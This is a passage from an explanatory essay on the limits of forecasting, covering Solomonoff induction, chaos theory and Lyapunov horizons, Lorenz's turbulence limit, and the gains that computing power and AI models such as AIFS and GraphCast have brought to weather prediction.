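Making the models larger has helped much less than pretraining did. Toto 2.0's largest version has over 100 times as many parameters as its 22-million version, but its error is only 4 percent lower. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models*, fitted a formula to results from 21 models. In that formula, the logarithm of the error includes the term

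−0.001846 × ln N × ln L

where N is the number of parameters in millions and L is the number of past values that the model receives. With 4,096 past values, doubling the parameters cuts the error by about 1 percent. The benefit is larger with a longer history, but extra history itself stops helping at some point. By the same formula, that point is about 4,200 past values for a model with 100 million parameters and about 4,800 for one with 2.5 billion.

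These small gains could mean that the models are close to the irreducible error, or that they are using their extra parameters badly. It is hard to tell which, partly because time-series forecasting has no human standard to use as a reference for the upper limit of performance (*It's TIME*, 2026). New information can still help. Meyer and colleagues gave one of their models facts about the future that a forecaster would already know, such as planned promotions. Across 30 tasks, this reduced its error by a further 6.3 percent of the seasonal naive forecast's error, with no change to the model.

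### A learner with unlimited computation

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff described a learner that, at the opposite extreme from take-the-best, considers every possible computer program. Suppose the data are a sequence of 0s and 1s. Each program starts with a weight that halves for every extra bit in its length. The learner drops the programs that contradict the bits seen so far. The probability that the next bit is 1 is then the share of the remaining weight held by programs that output 1 next. After a long run of 1s, for instance, the very short program "print 1 forever" outweighs longer programs that switch to 0 later. This preference for short programs guards against overfitting, because a program that memorises coincidences has to be long.

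Solomonoff also proved a limit on this learner's mistakes. Let q be the true probability that the next bit is 1, given the bits so far, and let p be the learner's probability. If some program of K bits can calculate the true probabilities, then

total expected (p − q)² ≤ (ln 2 ÷ 2) × K ≈ 0.35 × K

apart from a constant that depends on the programming language. The total runs over every prediction the learner will ever make. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) gives the limit in this form, while *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives one twice as large because it counts the squared gaps for both 0 and 1, like the 0 to 2 version of the Brier score.

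For a process with a 1,000-bit program, the avoidable part of the learner's Brier score adds up to at most about 347, so over a million predictions it averages no more than 0.00035. By comparison, superforecasters led other participants by about 0.06 in the first year of their tournament. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* explains that, in the long run, the learner does as well as a forecaster who knew the true probabilities from the start.

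The limit on total error depends on the length of the program, not on the number of combinations. Twenty variables might affect prices only through a rule such as "prices double if ports are closed and grain stocks are low". The program for that rule is short, so the learner needs only modest data to find it among the million combinations. But if every combination had its own arbitrary yes-or-no outcome, the program would have to list them all and would be about a million bits long. The limit on total error would then be about 363,000, which guarantees very little until there are millions of cases. With unlimited computation, a learner can find any computable regularity, and can find a simple one from little data, but it can't make up for missing data when there is no simple rule.

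It can't remove noise either. The limit applies only to (p − q)², the avoidable part of the error. A learner predicting a fair coin soon settles on 50 percent, and its Brier score then stays at 0.25.

No one can build this learner, because its predictions are uncomputable and a real machine can only approach them by searching through more and more programs, as *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011) explains. There are about 10³⁰ possible strings of 100 bits. A machine that tested a billion billion of them per second would need about 40,000 years, and each extra bit would double that time. This is an example of Lawrence's point about exponentially growing computation. Even an enormous increase in speed would let a brute-force search reach only slightly longer programs. A machine has to use shortcuts to get further, and the proof doesn't cover those.

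The guarantee is also weaker when only part of the data follows a pattern, as is often the case in real records. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, discuss sequences in which every second bit repeats the one before it, such as 00 11 00 00 11. If the first bit of each pair comes from a fair coin, the whole process has a short program and the limit above applies. If those first bits follow no describable process, the learner's errors on the repeated bits still shrink to zero, but perhaps slowly. For patterns in general, the limit on the total squared error grows exponentially with the length of the pattern's program.

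### How much a few observations can reveal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used Solomonoff's learner as a standard of comparison in the 2008 story *That Alien Message*. In the story, stars begin to flicker at one bit per second, sending about four million bits in a month and a half. Humans, who have an average IQ of 140, work out that the bits form a picture of a space with unfamiliar dimensions. A new picture arrives every ten years. From the second picture, physicists start to work out the space's laws of motion, and by the fifth they can predict almost exactly what will arrive. The senders live much more slowly and don't realise how much the humans have learned. Humanity stands for a fast AI and the senders for its human makers.

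Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein was far from using evidence efficiently. He says that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading one. He accepts that finite evidence sets a limit, because each bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities. But 30 bits can narrow a billion equally likely possibilities down to one, and a webcam frame contains far more than 30 bits. Someone who eliminated only a quarter of the remaining possibilities with each bit would need about 72 bits.

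A contest in 2022 tested a small version of the idea. The organiser used a short program to generate a file of 2,095 numbers and gave people two weeks to work out how. They solved it in two days. The organiser concluded that the puzzle had been too easy, because the file used a standard number format, recorded every step of the process and contained no noise. The harder follow-up, *Challenge*, used a similarly short program that took nearly ten minutes to run, so checking even one guess could be slow.

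The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, replied in 2023 that a video of a falling apple doesn't provide the right evidence. The first few frames reveal a lot, but the 2,001st adds almost nothing to the first 2,000, so counting bits exaggerates how much one can learn from a video. Newton's law of gravity predicts that two apples falling side by side pull on each other, but a gentle breeze pushes on each apple billions of times harder. The apples therefore don't visibly move towards each other, which seems to count against the law. The video also fits many other explanations, such as a camera on an accelerating spaceship. To illustrate the problem, titotal showed readers pictures of an apple and some grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics, made by programs that contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

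Some readers answered that Yudkowsky had only claimed that general relativity would be one hypothesis among many. They argued that the theory might look about as simple as Newton's law to a mind that had already explored all of the mathematics, and that the basic laws of physics might fit in a few kilobytes. Others pointed out that the laws alone don't predict a video. The learner would also have to infer that there was a camera, a planet and an apple, and describing those could take far more bits than describing the laws.

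Yudkowsky's general claim that people leave much of the information in their evidence unused still holds despite these objections, but the apple example is much weaker. A fast enough mind might well think of general relativity, but it would still need grounds to rely on the theory's predictions. Physicists needed measurements of Mercury's orbit and of starlight passing close to the Sun. Even measuring the gravitational pull between two objects in a laboratory took a purpose-built experiment, in which Henry Cavendish used a 160-kilogram ball and a delicate balance shielded from the wind.

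## Why small errors grow, and how little extra precision buys

Even a forecaster who knows exactly how a system works has to start from a measurement of its present state, and every measurement is slightly off. Until the nineteenth century, scientists assumed that a nearly correct start leads to a nearly correct forecast, as Physics Today's *Chaos at fifty* recounts. This is true of comets over a few centuries, so Clairaut could use old, imperfect sightings to predict when Halley's comet would return. The assumption fails in a chaotic system because the starting error grows exponentially.

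### The Lyapunov exponent and the forecast horizon

Imagine two copies of the same system that start a tiny distance δ₀ apart. If the system is chaotic, the gap after a time t is roughly

δ(t) ≈ δ₀ × e^(λt)

The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average of (1/t) × ln(δ(t)/δ₀) over a very long time, for a gap so small that it never approaches the size of the system. Errors grow if λ is positive.

Suppose a forecast is useful until its error reaches some tolerance Δ. Setting δ(t) equal to Δ and solving for the time gives the forecast horizon:

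T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ / δ₀)

Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues point out in *Predictability* that λ largely determines the horizon, because the starting error and the tolerance enter only through a logarithm. A forecaster can't change λ, and each tenfold gain in measurement precision adds only 2.3/λ to the horizon. To compare systems, researchers often use the Lyapunov time, 1/λ, in which an error grows about 2.7-fold. A thousandfold gain in precision extends the horizon by 6.9 Lyapunov times.

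ChaosBook's *Geometry of chaos* (2012), part of an online physics textbook, calls a system chaotic only if errors grow and the motion stays within a limited region, so that separated paths keep folding back and mixing. Two balls that bounce off a single disk get further apart, but their motion isn't chaotic because they fly away.

The logistic map, a rule that turns one number between 0 and 1 into another, meets both conditions:

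x → 4x(1 − x)

Starting from 0.3, it gives 4 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.84, then 4 × 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.5376, and so on. The table compares this sequence with one that starts from 0.301.

| Step | From 0.300 | From 0.301 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.301 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.533 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.994 | 0.996 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.088 | 0.069 | 0.019 |
| 7 | 0.872 | 0.765 | 0.107 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.719 | 0.271 |
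| 10 | 0.043 | 0.620 | 0.577 |

The gap grows unevenly. It shrinks at step 3 because both numbers were close to 0.5, where the curve is nearly flat, so similar inputs give almost the same output. Over many steps, the growth averages a doubling per step, so λ is ln 2, or about 0.69.

The doubling is easier to see if we write x as sin²(πθ). The rule then doubles θ and drops the whole-number part. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, so each step uses up one digit of the starting value. A measurement accurate to ten binary digits supports a forecast of about ten steps, after which the forecast depends on digits that nobody measured. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds about ten digits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and so extends the forecast by about ten steps.

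More computing power can reduce the rounding errors in such a forecast, but not the error in measuring the starting value. Suppose the starting value is exactly 0.3. An ordinary computer keeps about 16 decimal digits, and its rounding errors double like any other error, so its forecast is worthless after roughly 50 steps. A computer that kept 1,000 digits could forecast about 3,300 steps. But if 0.3 is a measurement that could be off by 0.001, both computers' forecasts fail at around the tenth step.

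Errors in the rule grow too. If the true multiplier is 4 and the forecaster uses 3.999, each step adds an error of up to 0.00025. These errors grow until the forecast is useless after about 12 steps, even if the starting value is exact. Computation can help here, because the forecaster could detect the wrong multiplier by testing it against a long record of past values.

A long record of readings helps much less in estimating the present state than in estimating earlier ones. Suppose a forecaster takes a reading at every step for 20 steps, each accurate to 0.001. A computer could work out the first value to about one part in a billion, because any larger error would have grown enough to contradict the final reading. But it could hardly improve on the final reading, which the forecast has to start from, because there are no later readings to check it against.

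### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Early in the eighteenth century, long before Laplace's essay, Gottfried Leibniz used colliding spheres to argue that everything in the world proceeds with mathematical certainty. He wrote that someone with enough insight and memory would see the future "in the present as in a mirror". ChaosBook quotes the passage and uses the same kind of system, balls that collide and rebound, as its main example of chaos.

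In a 2023 article for AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI, Jeffrey Heninger calculated how far ahead such a mind could predict the path of a pinball. His pinball machine has three round disks of radius R at the corners of a triangle, with a gap of L between neighbouring disks. It has no friction or slope, and the player tries to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

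Let b be the distance by which the ball's path misses the centre of a disk. The ball strikes the disk at an angle θ to the surface's perpendicular, where b = R sin θ. If the aim is off by a small amount db, the angle is off by dθ = db / (R cos θ). The rebound doubles the angular error to 2dθ, and the two possible paths spread apart as the ball travels at least a distance L to the next disk. The new error is therefore at least

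L × 2dθ = (2L/R) × db / cos θ ≥ (2L/R) × db

With disks of radius 2 cm set 5 cm apart, 2L/R is 5, so the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce. An error of 10⁻¹⁰ m, about the diameter of an atom, grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than a disk's radius, so a ball that should hit the centre of a disk could miss the disk altogether.

The horizon formula gives the same answer with λ = ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce. A launcher accurate to a tenth of a millimetre allows about three predictable bounces, and making it a million times more accurate adds fewer than nine. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces, however exact its simulation. He says a superintelligence might do better than humans after eight bounces by designing better cameras and machining the parts more precisely. Those gains would come from measuring and controlling the start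 more precisely, not from calculating the path faster.

Heninger adds that quantum mechanics forbids a start more precise than an atom's width. He is right that there is a quantum limit, but for an object as heavy as a pinball it is far smaller than an atom. The uncertainty principle says that the more exactly a ball's position is fixed, the less exact its velocity must be, and an error in velocity becomes an error in position by the time the ball reaches the next disk. Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, combine the two effects for colliding balls of mass m that travel a distance l at speed v:

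uncertainty in aim = √2 × (a + ħl / (2amv))

Here a is the uncertainty in the ball's starting position and ħ is a constant of nature, about 10⁻³⁴ in standard units. Reducing a shrinks the first term but enlarges the second, so the total has a minimum. For a billiard ball that travels one metre at one metre per second, the minimum is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ m, roughly two million times smaller than an atom.

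An error that small in Heninger's machine would take about 21 bounces, rather than 12, to grow as large as a disk, so his ceiling is too low in principle. An atom's width is a more plausible practical limit, since the surfaces of the ball and disks consist of atoms. His argument still holds, because making the initial error two million times smaller adds only nine bounces.

The number of predictable collisions depends on the objects. Albrecht and Phillips calculate that quantum uncertainty dominates after about eight collisions in a game of billiards with balls a metre apart, about 25 in a bumper car ride, and less than one for molecules of air. *A Deterministic Model of Free Will* (2025) calculates that an error of 10⁻³⁵ m, the Planck length, makes the direction of a billiard ball completely uncertain after about 16 collisions.

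Solving the quantum equations exactly would not extend the forecast. Heninger explains that the wave describing the ball's possible positions spreads at the same rate as the ordinary error. After 12 bounces it is several centimetres wide, and a bounce or two later it covers the whole machine. The calculation then gives a probability for each place, but nobody knows how to calculate where the ball will appear. Professional players still score well, relying more on control than on prediction to keep the ball out of the chaotic parts of the table.

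### Lorenz's stronger limit

In the pinball machine, each gain in precision adds as many predictable bounces as the last, until quantum uncertainty prevents further gains. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that some fluids cannot be predicted beyond a fixed time, however small the starting error. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, contrasts this with Lorenz's 1963 three-equation model of chaos, which can be forecast as far ahead as needed if the starting error is small enough. The 1969 argument was also the basis for Lorenz's question, in a 1972 talk, about whether a butterfly in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas.

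A turbulent fluid contains eddies of many sizes. An eddy's turnover time is roughly its width divided by the speed of its flow. Smaller eddies flow more slowly, but they turn over sooner because their width shrinks by a larger factor than their speed. In the standard theory of turbulence, which Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1941, an eddy half as wide as another turns over in 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63, of the time.

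An error in one eddy takes about one turnover time to disturb the eddy twice as wide. If the largest eddy has a turnover time of T₀, an error that starts among much smaller eddies ruins the forecast of the largest after

T = T₀ × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + 0.63³ + …)

Each term is the time the error spends at one size. However many terms we add, the total never exceeds T₀ / (1 − 0.63), or about 2.7 T₀.

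| Width of the eddies where the error starts, compared with the largest | Horizon |
|---|---|
| Equal | 1.00 T₀ |
| 1/2 | 1.63 T₀ |
| 1/4 | 2.03 T₀ |
| 1/8 | 2.28 T₀ |
| About 1/1,000 | 2.69 T₀ |
| About 1/1,000,000 | 2.70 T₀ |

If the largest eddy takes a day to turn over, measuring eddies down to a millionth of its width instead of a thousandth would extend the forecast by about 24 minutes.

The same series applies to errors that come from limited computing power. A computer model of a fluid divides space into boxes and treats each box as uniform. Palmer points out that even with perfect observations, this creates an error at the scale of a box. A faster computer can use smaller boxes, but each halving of the box size extends the forecast by less than the one before. And unless someone has measured the smaller eddies, the finer model must start with guesses about them.

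Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, examined error growth in a simplified turbulence model with up to 28 variables, each representing eddies half as wide as the one before. They measured how quickly errors of different sizes grew. The smallest errors grew at a constant rate, as in ordinary chaos. Above a certain size, an error twice as large grew only a quarter as fast. In that range the horizon is roughly

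T ≈ T₀ × (Δ² − δ₀²) / U₀²

where U₀ is the speed of the largest eddies and both errors are errors in speed. If the tolerance equals U₀, cutting the starting error from 10 percent of U₀ to 1 percent extends the horizon from 0.99 T₀ to 0.9999 T₀. This formula puts the ceiling at 1 T₀ and the sum above puts it at 2.7 T₀, because both are order-of-magnitude arguments that don't fix the exact multiple.

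### When Lorenz's limit does not apply

The argument holds only if small eddies turn over faster than large ones, which depends on how the fluid's energy is spread among them. Physicists describe this spread with a power law, k⁻ⁿ, where k is larger for smaller eddies. *Chaotic measures as an alternative to spectral measures for analysing turbulent flow* (2024) gives Lorenz's turnover time as proportional to k^((n−3)/2). In Kolmogorov's theory n is 5/3, which gives the ratio of 0.63. If n is 3, eddies of every size take equally long to turn over, so each halving adds as much time as the last and the total has no limit.

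Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2019), in *Atmospheric predictability*, agree that the horizon has no fixed limit when n is above 3. But at exactly 3, their simulations still pointed to a finite horizon, and they could not explain the disagreement with Lorenz. For the atmosphere they use n = 5/3, the value for its smaller motions, because whether a limit exists depends on the eddies just above the size at which friction dominates.

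Rotunno and Snyder describe a criticism of Lorenz's model in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, which is that it combines an equation for two-dimensional flow with the distribution of energy across scales found in three-dimensional turbulence. Leung and colleagues credit them with showing that the energy distribution matters much more than the choice of equation.

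Friction is another exception. Below a fraction of a millimetre in air, viscosity smooths out the motion, so there are no smaller eddies. Errors below that level grow exponentially again, and better measurement again extends the forecast with no fixed limit. For two-dimensional flow with viscosity, this follows from a proof by the mathematician Olga Ladyzhenskaya. For three-dimensional flow, Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether Lorenz's limit was a strict mathematical property of the equations.

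The exception is useless in practice. Valadão and colleagues consider a wind of 10 metres per second with eddies a kilometre across, which turn over in 100 seconds. By their formula, predicting for one turnover time within the friction-dominated range would require a starting error about 10^13,700 times smaller than the flow's smallest speeds. The random motion of molecules would swamp the measurement long before it reached that precision. When the researchers added such noise to their model, two copies with identical starting states still drifted apart.

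Their work also shows that a disturbance smaller than the friction scale shrinks at first, sometimes by several orders of magnitude, before it starts to grow. It can become so weak that nobody could distinguish it from the random motion of molecules, so the flap of one particular butterfly may not matter.

Some researchers doubt that tiny eddies are the main problem for forecasters. In simulations of two winter storms, Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that the starting errors were largest at the longest wavelengths. They suggest that such errors may often limit regional forecasts before errors spread up from the smallest scales. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) argues that in two-dimensional flow without friction, interactions among many scales can make the large motions more predictable. If errors in the large motions dominate, measuring those motions better could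 still extend forecasts considerably, up to whatever limit the small eddies impose.

### What chaos leaves predictable

A chaotic system can be predictable for a very long time. Lorenz (1975) noted that the theory guarantees that predictability decays but does not give the rate. Each extra decimal digit in the starting measurement extends the forecast by 3.3 steps for the logistic map and 1.4 bounces for the pinball. For the inner planets, whose Lyapunov time is usually put at about five million years, it adds more than 11 million years. The Solar System is chaotic, but astronomers can easily predict where the planets will be next year.

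Averages and ranges often stay predictable after the exact path becomes unpredictable. For almost any starting value, the logistic map averages 0.5 in the long run. Its values fall below 0.1 about 20 percent of the time and between 0.45 and 0.55 only about 6 percent of the time. These probabilities apply at step 1,000 even if the starting value was never measured, and an ordinary measurement would not improve the forecast. ChaosBook explains that physicists turned from single paths to averages over all possible paths for this reason. The approach works best when only a few variables matter, and it has had limited success in economics and the life sciences, where noise hides the pattern.

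Heninger and Johnson describe two kinds of system in which even the averages may be unpredictable. In one, the long-run behaviour changes unpredictably. In the other, the system can settle into one of several patterns, depending on how it starts. They think a superintelligence might find regularities in such systems that people have missed, though it could not recover the information that chaos has destroyed.

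The horizon also varies with the starting state. In Lorenz's 1963 model, some groups of nearby starting points stay together for a long time, while others quickly scatter. A forecaster with enough computing power can tell which case applies by running an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starts like the Senior Apprentice's. The spread of the results shows when to give a confident answer and when to fall back on the long-run probabilities.

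### How learned models handle chaos

The horizon formula assumes that the forecaster knows the rule. A learned model has to infer the rule from data, and its mistakes shorten the forecast. A perfect model is a useful benchmark for judging it. If the tolerance is the size of the whole system, a perfect model's forecast lasts about 7 Lyapunov times when the starting state is known to one part in a thousand, and about 14 when it is known to one part in a million.

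A very simple baseline is to find the stretch of the record that most resembles the latest values and predict that whatever followed it will follow again. In *Context parroting* (2025), this kind of copying beat pretrained time-series models at forecasting chaotic systems they had not trained on. In one test, which used 512 past values from Lorenz's 1963 model, the pretrained model Chronos did extremely well, but by copying. The other models underestimated the oscillations and often drifted quickly towards the average. Predicting the average makes sense beyond the prediction horizon, but these models did so while the system was still predictable.

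Forecasting by copying what followed the closest past match improves slowly with more data. The states of Lorenz's 1963 model lie on a nearly two-dimensional surface, so a record ten times as long reduces the distance to the closest match only by a factor of about three. By the horizon formula, that extends the forecast by about one Lyapunov time.

Researchers have also trained models specifically on chaotic systems. *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026) tested one of them, *Panda* (2025), on a simulated food chain. Without any training on that system, Panda predicted several cycles accurately before its forecasts went wrong. Chronos-2, a general time-series model, had limited accuracy even at short range. Neither could forecast the food chain's collapse over the long term. Chaos eventually makes it impossible to predict each cycle, but it doesn't by itself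 explain missing a collapse, which is a change in the system's overall behaviour.

A model's design matters as well as its training data. *ChaosNexus* (2025) describes a model whose training penalises forecasts that visit the wrong mix of states, which helps long forecasts keep the right overall pattern. The researchers also trained an older forecasting network, FEDformer, on the same data, but it failed to capture the behaviour of Lorenz's 1963 model.

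A learned model can forecast accurately and still give the wrong limit on how far ahead the weather can be predicted. Palmer describes a 2023 experiment in which Tobias Selz and George Craig compared physics-based weather models with the AI model Pangu. They took pairs of slightly different starting states and made the differences a thousand times smaller. In the physics-based models, the remaining small-scale errors grew rapidly, as Lorenz's argument predicts. In Pangu they hardly grew at all. Palmer's explanation is that small-scale errors in real weather data are already about as large as they can get, so Pangu's training data contained no examples of them growing. Estimates based on Pangu would therefore greatly overstate the benefit of much better measurements.

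## What faster computers have done for weather forecasts

Since 1950, meteorologists have used computers to forecast the weather, a chaotic system in which small errors grow, and they can check every forecast within days. Weather forecasting therefore provides the longest record of how extra computing power improves predictions of such a system.

In 1904 Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed calculating future weather from the present weather and the laws of physics. Lewis Fry Richardson described how to do this in 1922, but he worked by hand with large time steps, and his results were unrealistic. The first computer forecasts, run on the US Army's ENIAC in 1950, took 24 hours to calculate 24 hours of weather (Yang 2025, *The First Compute Arms Race*). US agencies were issuing computer forecasts by 1955, and by 1960 these were starting to beat human forecasts.

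The ENIAC team used a simplified model in which air density depends only on pressure. The model happened to suit weather on the US east coast. Britain's Met Office preferred a model that also included temperature, but its borrowed computers were too slow to run it. The Met Office issued no routine computer forecasts until 1965.

### The steps of a forecast

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs one of the most accurate global forecasting systems. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) describes how the system worked at the time.

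A forecast starts with about ten million observations a day from satellites, balloons, aircraft, ships and ground stations. These observations contain errors and leave large gaps, so the computer combines them with its previous forecast for the same hours. Suppose the previous forecast gives 10 °C for a town, with a typical error of 1 °C, while a thermometer with a typical error of 0.5 °C reads 12 °C. If the errors are independent, the best weights are proportional to 1/error², so the thermometer counts four times as much. The combined estimate is 11.6 °C, with a typical error of 0.45 °C, which is smaller than either original error.

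ECMWF estimates the forecast's starting state for the whole planet at once, a step meteorologists call data assimilation. It searches for the state from which the model's run best fits both the previous forecast and all the observations over a 12-hour window. The search takes about 100 rounds of calculation.

Next, the model projects the estimated state forward in time. It divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses equations for motion, mass and heat to calculate the change in each box over a short time step. In 2015 the most detailed model had two million columns of boxes, each 16 km wide, and took 1,440 ten-minute steps to reach day ten. A thundercloud can be smaller than a box, so the equations can't represent it directly. Meteorologists add formulas for the average effect of such clouds on the box.

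Finally, ECMWF ran an ensemble of 50 coarser forecasts, each with small changes to the starting state and the model's physics. If 35 of the 50 predict rain for a town, the chance of rain is roughly 70 percent. Twice a day, the computer completed the full set of forecasts in two and a half hours, using about 40 billion column calculations.

### The cost of a finer grid

Smaller boxes represent mountains, clouds and storms better, but they require more computation. Halving the width of the boxes quadruples their number. The time step has to halve too, since otherwise a disturbance could cross a whole box in one step and the calculation would break down. Together, these changes require eight times as much computation, or 16 times as much if the boxes also become half as tall.

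The NOAA Science Advisory Board's *Exascale computation in NOAA for predicting weather and simulating climate change* (2016) shows how these factors combined at NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency. A leading US model of 1971 covered less than half the globe, with boxes 200 km wide and seven vertical levels, and its forecasts became useless after about three days. The global model of 2015 had boxes 13 km wide and 64 levels, which took about 75,000 times more computing power. Ensembles multiplied that by about 20, and better data assimilation doubled it, for a total increase of two to three million times.

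The latest halving of box width has improved forecasts only modestly. ECMWF's main physics model now uses boxes 9 km wide, and a related project runs it every day with 4.4 km boxes, which should take about eight times as much computation. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) reports that the finer model's errors in surface temperature and wind are a few percent smaller. Finer boxes help more with small, violent weather. When ECMWF halved the box width in its ensemble from 18 to 9 km, its forecasts of tropical cyclone intensity improved significantly.

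### A day per decade

Bauer and colleagues found that forecasts for three to ten days ahead had gained about one day of useful range per decade. The six-day forecast of 2015 was as accurate as the five-day forecast of 2005. Forecasters' computing power had grown about tenfold every five years, or a hundredfold per decade. Even if faster computers accounted for the whole gain, each extra day would have taken a hundredfold increase in computing power, and five more days at that rate would take ten billion times more.

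Weather forecasts are still improving, but unevenly. Haiden and colleagues report that the share of ECMWF's ensemble temperature forecasts with large errors fell from about 7 percent to 3 percent over 20 years. The average error in a tropical cyclone's position three days ahead is now just under 150 km, the lowest so far. Ensemble forecasts have improved more than the main single forecast, whose latest scores show no clear gain in how far ahead it can accurately predict large-scale pressure patterns.

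Thompson, Ge and Manso measured the link between computing power and forecast accuracy in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022). NOAA's average error in forecasting temperature three days ahead fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017. Each tenfold increase in NOAA's computing power was associated with a drop in error of about a third of a degree Fahrenheit (0.2 °C). The researchers made the same comparison in four other areas.

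| Area | Gain with ten times the computing power | Variation in performance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Weather, 3 to 7 days ahead | Temperature error about 0.3 °F lower | 73–94% |
| Chess | 242 rating points | 88% |
| Go | 246 rating points | 49% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point accuracy scale | 87% |
| BP's offshore oil exploration | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

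The protein figure comes from only five programs. The oil figure comes from one company, after the researchers removed the effect of wells getting harder to find. In all five areas, steady gains required exponentially growing computing power.

According to the fitted lines for weather, making the seven-day temperature forecast as accurate as the three-day forecast was in 2017 would take about four million times more computing power. The real requirement may be higher, because the lines can't stay straight. If they did, nine more tenfold increases in computing power would bring the three-day error down to zero, which is impossible if any of it is irreducible.

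### Observations and methods

Computing power, satellite data and scientific knowledge all grew over the same decades, so any of them would correlate with accuracy, and the high percentages in the table don't show that faster machines alone produced the gains. Thompson and colleagues reply that forecasters have tested the effect of computing directly, for instance by letting a one-hour calculation run for two hours to see whether the forecast improves. Such tests are good evidence that computing helps, but they don't measure how much of the historical improvement came from it. The researchers also count the algorithms needed to use the extra power as part of computing's contribution.

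Bauer and colleagues think the contributions are hard to separate because each depends on the others. A better model predicts instrument readings more accurately, which makes it easier to spot errors and use more of the observations. Those observations then improve the next forecast.

The southern hemisphere gives the clearest evidence that observations improve forecasts. It is mostly ocean and has few weather stations, and its forecasts used to be much worse than the northern hemisphere's. After 1999 the gap nearly closed, because new assimilation methods let ECMWF make much better use of satellite data. The same computer and model served both hemispheres, so faster calculation alone can't explain why the south caught up. But the assimilation methods needed a lot of computing and took more than ten years to develop.

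Gaps in observations can worsen forecasts for distant regions. Researchers traced errors in a six-day forecast for Europe in February 2014 to the tropical East Pacific, where there were few wind measurements. When they reran the forecast while keeping the weather in that region close to what was later observed, about half of the error over Europe disappeared.

Better methods can also improve forecasts substantially without a finer forecast model. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that an upgrade in November 2024 improved ECMWF's ensemble forecasts of the upper air more than any other single upgrade since 2011. The forecast model's grid boxes stayed the same size, but ECMWF changed how it represents uncertainty in the model's physics and began using more surface temperature readings. It also used a finer grid to estimate the starting state, so part of the gain came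 from extra computing.

### Forecasts without the equations

Machine-learning weather models have greatly reduced the computing needed to make an accurate forecast. They learn from about 40 years of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere several hours ahead directly from its current state. To forecast further ahead, they use each prediction as the next input. Most train on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which combines old observations with a physics model.

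Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues report in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) that these models, once trained, can run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than physics models. A physics model with 10,000 times more computing power could use boxes only about 22 times narrower.

ECMWF started issuing forecasts from its own AI model, AIFS, in February 2025 and from an AIFS ensemble that July. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that AIFS's errors are 5 to 15 percent lower than the physics model's for most variables, although its grid boxes are 31 km wide. The gain in forecast range depends on the measure. Haiden and colleagues estimate about a third of a day for the upper air, while *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports 12 to 24 hours. At the historical rate of one day per decade, these gains equal three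 to ten years of progress.

Both models start from the same estimate of the present weather, so AIFS's greater accuracy shows that the physics model was making avoidable errors. AIFS uses a different method, which removed some of them with much less calculation per forecast.

The AI ensemble does not always lead. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compared the two ensembles' forecasts of wind speed 10 metres above the ground and found the physics ensemble substantially better at every range. Statistical corrections to both narrowed the gap. ECMWF's advisers had noted that AIFS did better on the same variable, especially over Europe and flat terrain, so the result may depend on where the forecasts are compared.

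AIFS still relies on the computationally intensive physics-based system for both its training data and its starting state. When ECMWF upgraded the physics model in May 2026, it trained AIFS further on data from the new version, which clearly helped, according to ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*. AI models that aren't retrained on recent data tend to lose some of their lead over time.

Extreme weather is a weak point for AI models because they have few examples of it to learn from. AIFS predicts the paths of tropical cyclones better than the physics model does but underestimates their strength. *AIFS-TC* (2026) reports that Google's FNV3, which was trained specifically on cyclones, predicts intensity about as well as the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, and that AIFS does too with a simple learned correction.

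*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists unprecedented events among the known failures of AI weather models. It also cites evidence that a model can learn from similar events in other regions, so weather that is new to one place may still resemble weather in the model's training data. A physics model depends less on precedents, because the laws of motion and heat still apply in record-breaking weather.

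### Tuning a forecast with later weather

Meteorologists have long put the limit for predicting day-to-day weather at about two weeks. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) challenge this limit using GraphCast, Google DeepMind's AI weather model. They asked whether any starting state close to the recorded one would have led GraphCast to forecast the following weeks correctly.

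Researchers ran GraphCast forward from each of 732 starting times in 2020 and compared the forecast with what had happened. They then calculated how a small change in each starting value would affect the error, and adjusted all the values to reduce the error. They repeated this up to 100 times for the first two days of weather, then extended the period by three days at a time until it covered two weeks.

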